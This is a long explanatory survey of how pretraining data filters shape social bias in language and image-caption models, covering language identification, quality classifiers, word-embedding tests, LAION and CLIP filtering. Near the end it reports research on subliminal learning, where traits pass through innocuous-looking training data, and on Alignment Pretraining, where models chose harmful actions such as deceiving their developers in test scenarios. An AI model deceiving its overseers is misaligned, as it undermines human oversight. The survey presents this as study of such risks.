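A website's location affected filtering most during language identification, which is only meant to find English. One common identifier was 2.4 times as likely to put a page in its lowest-scoring group if the site was associated with Eastern Asia rather than Northern Europe. This is partly because 29% of the East Asian sites dealt with industrial equipment and similar products. But Asian sites still scored lowest on all four identifiers after the researchers controlled for topic and length. Some pages mixed English with another language, and on others the software misclassified local names as foreign text. Language identification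 can therefore remove English writing from Asia regardless of its quality.

### How much African American English remains

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas and colleagues measured African American English in 12 open datasets and found very little in any of them. They found the least in FineWeb-Edu, which had the strictest quality filter. A dialect model classified 0.03% of FineWeb's pages as African American English, but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's, about a thirtieth of the proportion.

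Much of the dialect text that remains after filtering doesn't reliably show how people speak. Native speakers thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they recognized features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to be written by a human, and others were corporate social media posts imitating the dialect to sell something. About 12% of the C4 pages that the dialect model identified shared at least eight consecutive tokens with hip hop lyrics. The native speakers also judged that about a quarter of the texts they rated reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed on this no more often than chance would predict, so the figure is unreliable.

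Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automatic filters, covering language, toxicity and quality, on equal numbers of pages in African American and White-aligned English. Thirteen of the 16 gave the African American English pages lower scores on average. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their examples of good text.

The count of 13 probably overstates the filters' bias against African American English. The researchers chose pages that the dialect model had given at least an 80% probability of being in the dialect, but native speakers who checked C4 had found no sign of it in most such pages. If these pages were similar, a quality filter should remove many of them. In a second test, most of the filters scored transcripts of real conversations in African American English above lyrics and tweets. That test had no matching transcripts in White-aligned English, so it can't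 show whether the filters penalize natural speech in the dialect. Conversation transcripts are rare online, and Deas and colleagues suggest that developers' choice of sources may matter more than the filters they use.

### Judging educational value

Many current classifiers are trained on a large language model's grades rather than on a set of good examples. The language model grades a sample of pages, and a small classifier that needs little compute learns to predict the grades. For FineWeb-Edu, the developers used Meta's Llama 3 to rate the educational value of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. Their prompt told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favor highly technical pages. They trained the small classifier on 410,000 of the ratings, tested it on the rest, and kept the pages it scored at least 3.

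Neither Gururangan and colleagues nor Lucy and colleagues tested a classifier of this kind, so the evidence on which groups it favors is more indirect. Its effect on topics is easier to measure. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that the classifier increased the share of text about education, history, culture and politics, and reduced the share about business, entertainment, travel and real estate. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted pages into 24 topics and 24 formats and compared this classifier with the one used for DCLM, another large dataset. The DCLM classifier's examples of good text are mostly chatbot conversations. Both classifiers increased the share of science, health, history and politics, and of tutorials and academic writing. The DCLM classifier kept much more text about entertainment and games, and more comment sections and creative writing. The choice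 between these filters therefore affects how much informal writing a model learns from.

Style affects the score even when the content stays the same. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to preserve the information. The average educational score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted, a large change for a filter that keeps only about 8% of the text. This puts people who explain things well in a chatty or personal way at a disadvantage.

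The clearest evidence about a social group comes from tests of trained models. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports the perplexity of models trained on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing among.

| Text to predict | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets in African American English | 247 | 575 |
| Tweets in White-aligned English | 99 | 192 |

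Any model trained on educational pages will be worse at predicting tweets, and perplexity nearly doubled even for tweets in White-aligned English. For tweets in African American English, perplexity was already much higher and rose by a factor of 2.3, so the strict filter widened an already large gap.

The developers also checked which words were distinctive of pages that mention each group. In FineWeb, "Jewish" and "Christian" were linked with "dating" and "singles", and "woman" with "dating", "love" and "family". In FineWeb-Edu, "man" was slightly linked with "war", "great" and "king", and "woman" with "pregnancy", "cancer", "mother" and "children". The developers say such links are expected in educational writing about history and health, and that the gender, religion and age biases they examined are not strong. But the filter mostly replaced the associations of dating sites with those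 of textbooks, and a model that learns the textbook associations still learns to link men with ruling and women with having children.

### Whether capable models need quality filters

The usual defence of quality filters is that models trained on the text they keep perform better, which is often true for models of modest size. When the FineWeb developers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb, its score rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of science questions.

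The benefit depends on the test, however. *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small open model, found that FineWeb-Edu gave better results on academic questions and DCLM on common-sense ones, and its developers settled on a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM. The benefit can also depend on the model's size. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), models had to judge whether one statement follows from another. Compared with RefinedWeb, which uses no quality classifier, FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy by 5.0 points for a model with 240 million parameters but lowered it by 4.4 points for one with a billion. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) compared six strengths of the GPT-3-style filter and found that aggressive filtering made models worse.

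Much of the gain from the FineWeb-Edu classifier doesn't require judging individual pages. Wettig and colleagues copied FineWeb-Edu's proportions of topics and formats, but picked pages at random within each combination. Average accuracy on nine tasks was 51.6% without a quality filter, 54.2% with the classifier and 53.8% with the copied proportions, which is 84% of the improvement. The random selection also stayed much closer to ordinary web text, with a perplexity of 12.9 on held-out pages, compared with 12.1 for no quality filter and 14.7 for the classifier. Choosing pages this way would still shrink whole topics, but it wouldn't penalize a writer for sounding unlike Wikipedia. The method isn't a general substitute for a quality classifier, since it recovered only 35% of the gain from DCLM's.

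Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, challenge the defence more directly. They took a random sample of Common Crawl containing 670 million tokens, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of several sizes on each version for as long as the results kept improving or their budget allowed. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filtered versions than with the unfiltered sample, however long they trained it. At 330 million parameters or more, the model trained on the unfiltered sample eventually did best. It outperformed even the model trained on text filtered by the DCLM pipeline, which includes a quality classifier, and still did so after the researchers added more text to the DCLM version to make up for the 98% the pipeline discards. Mohri and colleagues think a large model can learn from poor text without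 the poor text interfering with what it learns from good text.

Developers don't yet have enough computing power to use this result at full scale. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would start to beat filtering at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, around 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. This estimate is a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. It also uses RefinedWeb as the filtered alternative, so it doesn't show when quality classifiers in particular stop helping. Filtering is best seen as a way to save computing, which is a good reason to filter but doesn't justify any particular filter's choice of text.

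The experiment also does not suggest that unfiltered data would give a less biased model. Mohri and colleagues measured how well models predict text and answer ordinary questions, and did not test for bias. They distinguish between junk, which a large model can learn to tell apart from other text, and text that is wrong in a consistent way. A model of any size would learn the wrong capital from enough pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France. A skewed portrayal of a social group, repeated across thousands of well-written pages, is much more like consistently wrong text than junk.

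## Stereotypes in text that contains nothing offensive

A language model can learn a stereotype from sentences that are individually harmless. Filters should usually keep such sentences, because nothing is wrong with any of them.

### How ordinary sentences add up

Suppose a training set has 1,000 sentences in which a pronoun refers to a nurse, and 900 use "she" and 100 use "he". Pretraining adjusts the model to lower its loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each word it has to predict. If the model gives "she" a probability of *q* and "he" 1 − *q*, its average loss on these pronouns is −0.9 ln *q* − 0.1 ln(1 − *q*). This is lowest, at 0.33, when *q* is 0.9. If the model gave the two pronouns equal probability, the loss would be 0.69. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the text, whether these come from the labor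 market, reporters' habits or prejudice.

Now suppose a toxicity filter removes 20 offensive sentences, all of which use "she". That leaves 880 sentences with "she" and 100 with "he", so the share with "she" falls only from 90.0% to 89.8%. Although the filter has made no mistakes, the model will still learn almost the same association.

Researchers often measure associations like this with pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For a group *g* and a word *w*, it is

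PMI(*g*, *w*) = log₂ [ *p*(*g*, *w*) / (*p*(*g*) × *p*(*w*)) ]

where *p*(*g*, *w*) is the probability that a sentence contains both, and *p*(*g*) and *p*(*w*) are the probabilities that it contains each. PMI is 0 if the two occur together as often as chance would produce, 1 if they do so twice as often, and negative if they do so less often. It is the logarithm of the ratio computed earlier for immigrants and crime.

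If the nurse sentences belong to a set of 100,000 sentences about people, half with "she" and half with "he", the PMI of "nurse" and "she" is log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or 0.848, before filtering and 0.845 after. To balance the pronouns by deletion, a developer would have to remove 800 of the original 900 nurse sentences with "she", at least 780 of them harmless.

The way software picks words from the model's probabilities can strengthen the association further. If it draws each word at random in proportion to the word's probability, about 90% of nurses in the output will be called "she", but if it always picks the most likely word, all of them will be.

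### What people choose to write down

People don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen, so a model may not learn the world's true proportions even from a large amount of text. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) call this gap reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. "Won the race" was six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners. Plane crashes came up more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and about 101,000 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

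Gordon and Van Durme attribute the gap to what people think is worth saying. Writers leave out what readers already know, so they are more likely to mention a pencil's color if it is blue than if it is yellow. They also write more about what they value or find interesting, even if it is common. Genre matters too, since sports pages report far more matches than crimes. The researchers recount that Cyc, a large database of common knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it contained only famous people from that period.

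Their examples are mostly about events and objects, but the same reasoning applies to portrayals of social groups. A local newspaper reports that police questioned two immigrants about thefts, but not that several hundred other immigrants went to work that day. The report can be accurate, and readers who live in the town can allow for what it leaves out. A model trained only on text has much less information to correct for the omission. Removing false or hateful pages doesn't help, because the distortion comes from the lack of writing about ordinary days.

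Reporting bias can also make text appear to contradict a stereotype. If writers specify "male nurse" but see no need to write "female nurse", counting those two phrases would make it seem that most nurses are men, while counting the pronouns used for nurses would make it seem that most are women. Anyone measuring an association in text therefore has to choose carefully what to count.

### Testing word vectors for associations

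The best-known measurements come from word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for no relation.

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, used embeddings to imitate the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair one concept with another. Their version compares two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, with two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*. For each target word *w*, the researchers compute

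*s*(*w*) = (mean cosine of *w* with the words in *A*) − (mean cosine of *w* with the words in *B*)

The effect size is then

*d* = (mean of *s* over *X* − mean of *s* over *Y*) / (standard deviation of *s* over all the words in *X* and *Y*)

In an invented example, *X* contains "nurse" and "librarian", *Y* contains "surgeon" and "engineer", *A* is a list of female words, and *B* is a list of male words.

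| Word | Mean similarity to female words | Mean similarity to male words | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| librarian | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| surgeon | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| engineer | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

The means are 0.15 and −0.15, and the sample standard deviation of the four scores is 0.183, so *d* is 0.30 / 0.183, or 1.64. The maximum possible value is 2. To check whether a result could be due to chance, the researchers look at every way of dividing the target words into two equal sets and count how many give at least as large a difference. Four words can be divided in only six ways, so even this strong effect would arise by chance one time in six, which is why real tests need longer lists.

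Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran the test on an embedding trained on 840 billion tokens from Common Crawl. Flower names were closer to pleasant words than insect names were, with an effect size of 1.50. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (1.41). Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words (1.81), and male terms were closer to science and female terms to the arts (1.24). These effect sizes can't be compared with those from the human test, because they describe variation among words, not people.

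Results from Common Crawl alone wouldn't show that harmless text is enough to produce stereotypes, because web text includes plenty of abuse. But the researchers repeated every test with an embedding trained on Google News and again found large effects throughout. Hate speech is unlikely to explain associations learned from professionally edited news.

They also compared the embedding with employment statistics. Across 50 occupations, the correlation between an occupation's closeness to female words and the percentage of its American workers who were women was 0.90. The embedding therefore ranks occupations in about the right order, but the associations could still be too strong or too weak throughout, so the correlation is not enough to support the view that they are simply knowledge.

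Caliskan-Islam and colleagues conclude that a purely technical rule can't separate prejudice from other learned associations, because only its consequences distinguish it. Their example is simple software that rates the mood of film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word is. It would rate a review lower if the actors had African American names. The association between names and pleasantness is the same kind of statistic as the one between flowers and pleasantness, so a filter designer has to know some history to tell which one matters.

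### The articles behind an association

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, estimated how much each article in a collection contributes to an association in a word embedding. Deleting each article in turn, retraining the embedding and repeating the test would take far too long for a large collection, so they estimated how the word vectors would shift if they subtracted the article's contribution to the counts of which words occur together. They applied the method to 20 years of *New York Times* articles and the association of men with science and women with the arts. To check the estimates, they removed sets of articles and retrained the embedding, and the measured changes closely followed the predicted ones.

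Most of the articles that strengthened the association were about the work of male scientists and engineers. One was an obituary of an astronomer at the US Naval Observatory, and another listed 60 new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. One of the articles that weakened the association was a report on the pay gap in astronomy. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms, so a search for "he" near "science" would have missed them.

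Removing the 1,000 articles that most strengthened the association, just 0.07% of the collection, reversed it. This is limited evidence that careful deletion works, because the result partly reflects a weakness of the test. A few articles can greatly shift the vectors of rare words such as "astronomy" and "hers", and each rare word counts as much in the average as a common one. Removing 10,000 articles, still less than 1%, gave stronger evidence. It cut the effect size in a second kind of embedding from 1.35 to 0.11 and also changed a different measure of gender bias.

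So deletion can weaken an association if the developer knows exactly which one to target. Removing articles at random almost never made a significant difference. A developer would need a new list of articles for every association, and would be deleting accurate, useful obituaries and award announcements.

### Wikipedia and the open web

Another option is to train on text that people have already moderated. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* using BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words. They trained four sizes, from 11 million to 110 million parameters, on English Common Crawl text, Wikipedia, or both.

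To measure hostility, the researchers had each model complete phrases about some 50 groups, such as "Muslim people are", and used a classifier to rate how negative the completions were. The models trained on Common Crawl were the most negative, and the larger ones were generally more negative than the smaller ones. They often supplied words such as "stupid" and "sick", and one completion was "Muslim people are dangerous". The models trained on Wikipedia were the least negative, and their negative completions tended to be words such as "injured" and "wounded".

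The gender results showed the opposite pattern. For 28 occupations, the researchers measured how much mentioning the occupation raised the model's probability of "she", and subtracted how much it raised the probability of "he". This is in effect the occupation's PMI with "she" minus its PMI with "he", calculated from the model's probabilities instead of counts. As the models got larger, the gap between the pronouns grew slightly for those trained on Wikipedia and seemed to shrink for those trained on Common Crawl. "Nurse" was among the occupations with unusual gaps regardless of the training data.

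A comparison of the two datasets offers a partial explanation. "Professor" and "teacher" occurred with male pronouns significantly more often in Wikipedia than in the Common Crawl text. Ali and colleagues suggest that this reflects Wikipedia's biographies, most of which are about men. But most of the differences between the datasets were not significant, and Wikipedia was not consistently more stereotyped, since "nurse" and "teacher" occurred with female pronouns more often in the Common Crawl text.

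These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers trained them for only 8,000 steps, so the trends with model size may not extend to modern models. The experiment is still good evidence that hostility and gender stereotyping can vary independently. A developer who measured only hostility would conclude that training on Wikipedia solves the problem and would miss the stereotypes that the larger models learned from it.

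### Finding and removing negative portrayals

Toxicity classifiers look for abusive language, but a sentence can portray a group negatively in polite words. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM software that looks for such portrayals. The software first searches for 97 keywords that can refer to groups, such as "Asian" and "blind". A small model then checks whether the keyword describes people, as in "Asian visitors" but not "Asian cuisine". A second model classifies the sentence's portrayal of the group as positive, negative or neutral. Both models were trained on examples labeled by a larger language model.

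The researchers applied the software to sentences from more than three million Common Crawl pages. They started with a ratio like the one behind PMI, but with comparable groups as the baseline. For "Arab", the words with the highest ratios were mostly related names, such as "Palestinian" and "Lebanese", which reveal little about stereotypes. They then calculated a similar ratio for how often each word came with a negative portrayal, and scored the word by the smaller of the two ratios. This put "terrorist" first. The same calculation for positive portrayals brought up "generosity" and "hospitality".

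To reduce the negative associations, Udagawa and colleagues deleted negative sentences until they made up at most 1% of the sentences about each group. In sentences about Arabs, "terrorist" then appeared at 46% of its former rate and "assaults" at 26%. In sentences about white people, "supremacist" fell to 19% of its former rate. Positive words appeared as often as before or slightly more often.

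This effect is much larger than the toxicity filter's in the nurse example, because here the deleted sentences are the ones that contain the association. But a 1% limit requires a lot of deletion. Over 20% of the sentences about white people were negative, and for a group with 200 negative sentences in 1,000, a developer would have to delete 192 of them to meet the limit.

Many of those sentences would be accurate. One of the researchers' examples of a negative sentence reports that three white men made racist comments while assaulting someone. Typical words in negative sentences about Black people included "cops", "shot", "fatally" and "misconduct", which suggests that many came from coverage of police violence. Deleting that coverage would make the portrayal of Black people less negative, but a model would also learn less about police violence against them.

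The method also does not remove neutral stereotypes. The software would keep "The nurse said she would be back soon" because it portrays nobody negatively. The researchers did not train a language model on the balanced text, so they could show only that the associations in the data had changed.

### Traits in data that never mentions them

In all these cases, the text at least mentions the group. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no apparent connection to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter tells a model that it loves cats and asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. Software discards any answer containing anything but numbers. The experimenter then trains a second copy of the model on the remaining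 lists, without telling it anything about cats. When asked for its favorite animal, the second copy names cats more often than it did before this training.

A content filter could not catch this, because the text contains nothing about cats. But Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on narrow conditions in the open models they tested. It occurred when they used LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and learning a small adjustment to them. The effect was strongest for adjustments of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the opening instructions. One model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a copy that favored wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when given the same opening instructions as in training,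 but in only about 13% when given none. Another model, Llama 3.1, showed no effect.

Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but the explanation remains untested there because OpenAI doesn't publish how its customers' training runs work. Still, subliminal learning is unlikely to be the source of most residual bias from web pages, because pretraining adjusts all of a model's parameters. It is more relevant to developers who train one model on another's output. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* that harmless-looking text written by a model can also pass on biases about social groups.

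### Where removal works well

Filtering can be very effective against technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on web text after removing documents about potentially dangerous biology. Their stricter filter searched for terms from a list and removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The resulting models had much less knowledge of the topic and performed normally on others. The knowledge was also hard to restore, even with further training on 300 million tokens of text about the topic. The main weakness was that a filtered model could still use a relevant passage in its prompt.

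In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) made the removal more precise by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. A classifier marks the tokens that concern an unwanted topic, and training then either skips predicting those tokens or hides them from the model. The researchers chose medicine as a harmless test topic and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing. Filtering whole documents was only equivalent to reducing the computing to about a 30th. The token-filtered model did about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The filter also became more effective as the models got larger.

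This is partly because models can learn from small fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some French even though its developers had chosen English documents, because a few of those documents quoted French phrases. A filter that removes whole documents must either keep such fragments or discard a lot of good text with them.

A token filter that skipped only the pronoun in the nurse sentences might not be enough, though Rathi and Radford did not try this. A reporter who writes "the girls on the night shift" or gives a nurse's first name conveys the same association without a pronoun. Gender is probably harder to filter than medical facts, which mostly come in recognizable vocabulary, because almost any sentence about a person can reveal the person's gender.

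O'Brien and colleagues suggest a more general distinction between precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, and tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require precise knowledge. This may be why filtering has been less reliable against such tendencies. They offer this as a hypothesis to reconcile their results with those of other teams, including Li and colleagues' finding that some toxic training data can help. The hypothesis fits stereotypes well, because a model doesn't need any particular document to associate nurses with women. It would still do so if a developer deleted half of the relevant documents at random.

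### Adding text instead

Where deleting sentences barely changes a proportion, a developer can add sentences instead. The simplest method is counterfactual data augmentation, in which software copies each sentence and swaps the gendered words in the copy. For example, it keeps "The nurse said she was tired" and adds "The nurse said he was tired". The 1,000 nurse sentences become 2,000, with 1,000 for each pronoun. If the developer does this across the whole dataset, the PMI of "nurse" and "she" drops from 0.848 to 0, and the dataset keeps all its original text.

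The swaps are difficult to do correctly. "Her" sometimes becomes "him" and sometimes "his", each first name needs a counterpart, and a sentence about a woman giving birth shouldn't be swapped at all. Swapping the gender in a news report about a real person makes the report false. The same problem makes the method awkward for other groups. Replacing "immigrants" with "locals" in the report about thefts would make it false, because the police didn't question any locals.

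The goal is also open to disagreement. A model trained on the balanced text will wrongly predict that half of all nurses are men, which will raise its loss on ordinary text. This may be an acceptable tradeoff for a model that writes stories or assesses job applicants, but in a model that estimates how many women work in hospitals, it is an error the developer has introduced.

The most striking evidence for adding text comes from research on a different problem, whether a model's behavior depends on how its training data describes AI systems. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One got ordinary web text, and a second got the same text without most discussion of AI. The other two got ordinary text plus model-written documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well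 for the other. The researchers then gave each model scenarios in which it had to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers.

| Training data | Harmful choices in scenarios that the added documents covered | Harmful choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behavior added | 51% | 40% |
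| Examples of good behavior added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped considerably more, and doing both worked about as well as adding examples alone. The first column may overstate the benefit of the added text, because the researchers had thousands of documents written for each of its scenarios. The second column is more convincing because none of the documents addressed its scenarios.

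The advantage also persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training included good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training before post-training gave most of the benefit. Average performance on seven general tests fell by at most four percentage points.

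Tice and colleagues did not test social bias, and their result may not carry over to it. The documents they added were about one character, the AI assistant, which the model was then asked to play. A developer who wanted to improve how social groups are portrayed would have to cover many groups and traits, and would first have to know which associations needed correcting and decide what proportions were right. Raising the share of men in the original 1,000 nurse sentences to a fifth would take 125 new sentences with "he", and raising it to half would take 800.

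## Image and caption datasets filtered by another model

Models that link images with text learn from captioned pictures, and developers often use another model trained on web data to choose those pictures. The filtering model's associations can therefore affect what the new model learns.

### How CLIP filtering works

Most captions in these datasets are alt-text, the short description that a web page stores with an image so that screen readers can read it aloud. Much of it is useless for training because it is a file name or a string of search terms. Developers commonly use CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, to find the pairs in which the text describes the image.

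CLIP converts images and texts into vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images so that each image's vector had a high cosine similarity with its own caption's vector and a low one with other captions' vectors. The similarity can then serve as a score for how well any new image and caption match.

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the nonprofit LAION used this score to build a public dataset of 5.85 billion pairs. Its software took images with alt-text from Common Crawl, detected the language of each caption, downloaded the images, and dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data. It then deleted English pairs with a similarity below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. These cut-offs removed about 90% of the 50 billion pairs. LAION removed suspected illegal content but kept other offensive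 images with a warning tag, so that users could decide whether to remove them.

An invented example shows how such a cut-off can strengthen an association. Suppose the web has accurately captioned photos of 800 female nurses and 200 male nurses. CLIP gives the women's photos an average score of 0.29 and the men's 0.27, because most nurses in its training data were women. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03, a cut-off of 0.28 keeps 63% of the women's photos and 37% of the men's. Women's share of the nurses rises from 80% to 87%. A model trained on the remaining photos would learn a stronger association between women and nursing than the web contains, and a developer who used that model as the next filter could strengthen the association again.

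Schuhmann and colleagues, who developed LAION, warn that because it was filtered on cosine similarity, "the dataset might exacerbate those biases already contained by CLIP". They add that outsiders can't easily assess those biases, because OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training data. They recommended the dataset only for academic research, but it supplied the training images for Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator.

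### What auditors found in LAION

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, had already given examples of the problem in an audit of LAION-400M, an earlier dataset with a cut-off of 0.3. They wrote two captions for a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. CLIP gave a score of 0.28 to the caption that called her an astronaut and 0.31 to the one that called her "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit", so only the false caption would have passed the filter. For Barack Obama's official portrait, an accurate caption scored below 0.3, and one that called him an illegal president born in Kenya scored above it.

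The researchers wrote these captions to find failures, so the examples don't show how often failures happen. The captions for Collins also differ in more than the word "housewife". The false one mentions her smile and orange suit, which are both in the photo, and those details may have raised its score.

Birhane and colleagues also searched the dataset itself and found that 34% of the pairs whose captions contained "desi", a word for South Asian people and things, had a term such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption or web address, as did 28% of those with "Latina". These figures may be too high, because the list of terms included "hot", which also occurs inside "photo" and "hotel". But LAION's safety tag, which was based only on the image, marked 79% of the "desi" pairs with such terms as unlikely to be explicit.

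A later audit found that the captions need their own filter. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran a hate speech classifier on captions sampled from LAION-400M and from the English part of LAION-5B, which has over two billion pairs. The classifier flagged 0.298% of the captions sampled from the smaller dataset and 0.344% of those from the larger one. The researchers suggest that the larger dataset's looser cut-off, 0.28 instead of 0.3, might explain part of the increase.

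In the larger dataset, the classifier flagged 6.25% of captions of images that LAION tagged as unsafe, and 0.24% of all other captions. LAION tagged only about 3% of LAION-5B's images as unsafe, so most of the hateful captions probably accompany images rated safe. A filter that checks only images would keep those captions.

Offensive pairs can pass a CLIP filter because an insulting caption can match its image well. The ordinary pairs that the filter deletes matter at least as much for residual bias.

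### Whose pictures pass the filter

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, measured what CLIP filtering removes. They took 12.8 million image-caption pairs from CommonPool, the unfiltered collection behind the DataComp dataset, and kept the 30% with the highest CLIP similarity scores, as DataComp's developers had done. They then compared each group's pass rate, the share of its pairs that the filter kept.

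Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed the CLIP filter less often than captions that mentioned other identities. Dodge and colleagues found the same tendency in C4's blocklist, but CLIP was not trained to detect offensive or sexual language. Pornography may still be part of the explanation. Hong and colleagues found 211 sexually explicit captions from sites classed as unsafe, and only 11 (5%) passed, compared with 30% overall. If captions with words such as "lesbian" come from pornographic sites more often than other captions do, that alone would lower their pass rate.

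The researchers ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 of the images and kept about 11,000 that showed a single face. Before filtering, the software classified 42% more faces as male than as female. After filtering, it classified 64% more as male, so women's share of the faces fell from about 41% to 38%. Among the youngest people, girls were more common than boys and passed the filter more often, but above the age of 20, men were more common than women and passed more often.

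Hong and colleagues call this pattern, in which groups that are already scarce lose a larger share of their pictures, "exclusion amplification". Their results for race don't fit it well. To classify faces by race, they compared each face's CLIP vector with those of people in a research database who had stated their own race and gender. Two-thirds of the faces were classified as White, but Black faces had the highest pass rate, followed by Latino, White and Asian faces. But the method relies on CLIP's own representations of faces, so it isn't an independent check on how CLIP treats each group.

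The clearest pattern was geographical. English captions made up 35.5% of the sample and passed 48% of the time, which implies that they made up about 57% of what remained. OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, so CLIP has less basis for scoring captions in other languages. Captions in Spanish, Dutch, French and German had the next highest pass rates, and most of the country domains with the lowest pass rates were non-Western. The differences between countries were smaller among English captions alone, though some persisted. A filter meant to check whether captions fit their images therefore also reduced the images' geographic coverage.

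Hong and colleagues also compared captions that used the same word but mentioned either men or women. Captions with "queen", "girl" or "valentines" passed the filter more often when they mentioned women, while those with "career", "technology" or "person" passed more often when they mentioned men. This is the closest evidence for the effect in the nurse example.

The unequal deletion rates don't prove that the filter is biased, because the captions may have differed in other ways. The researchers note that websites about one group might have better alt-text, which would raise that group's pass rate under any sensible filter. A stronger test would change only the person's gender or race in otherwise identical image-caption pairs. Whatever the cause, a model trained on the filtered data has fewer examples of the groups that lost more.

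### Comparing 131 trained models

If filters can alter a dataset's associations, models trained on different datasets should differ in bias. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, using 131 CLIP models with 102 million to 5 billion parameters. The models covered 55 architectures and 26 training datasets.

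The researchers gave every model 26 association tests and measured the results with the same effect size that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used for word vectors. Each test measured whether one group was closer than another to pleasant words or pictures. The tests compared European Americans with African Americans, women with men, young people with old people, flowers with insects, and musical instruments with weapons. Some tests used only text, some used only images, and others used both. In 79% of the 3,406 results, the association was in the direction the researchers expected from studies of people.

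They then fitted a regression to estimate how the effect size changed with the training dataset, its size, the model's architecture and its number of parameters. Only the choice of dataset had a statistically significant effect. The coefficients below are the estimated differences in effect size from models trained on CC12M, a dataset of 12 million pairs.

| Training dataset | Difference from CC12M |
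|---|---|
| DFN | 0.608 |
| CommonPool | 0.399 |
| Merged-2B | 0.396 |
| WebLI | 0.387 |
| DataComp | 0.360 |
| OpenAI's original CLIP data | 0.351 |
| LAION | 0.333 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.314 |

DFN stands for "data filtering networks". Its developers selected the image-caption pairs with a neural network trained for that purpose. Ghate and colleagues conclude that filters designed to improve performance tend to increase bias, and that neural filters increase it most. The other seven coefficients are close together, so the evidence about neural filters depends heavily on DFN.

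The comparison is also observational, because the researchers tested existing models and didn't train matched models on differently filtered versions of the same data. CC12M is an unusual baseline because its developers replaced people's names with the word "person", which removed some signals of gender and ethnicity. Ghate and colleagues think this may explain its lower scores but didn't test the idea.

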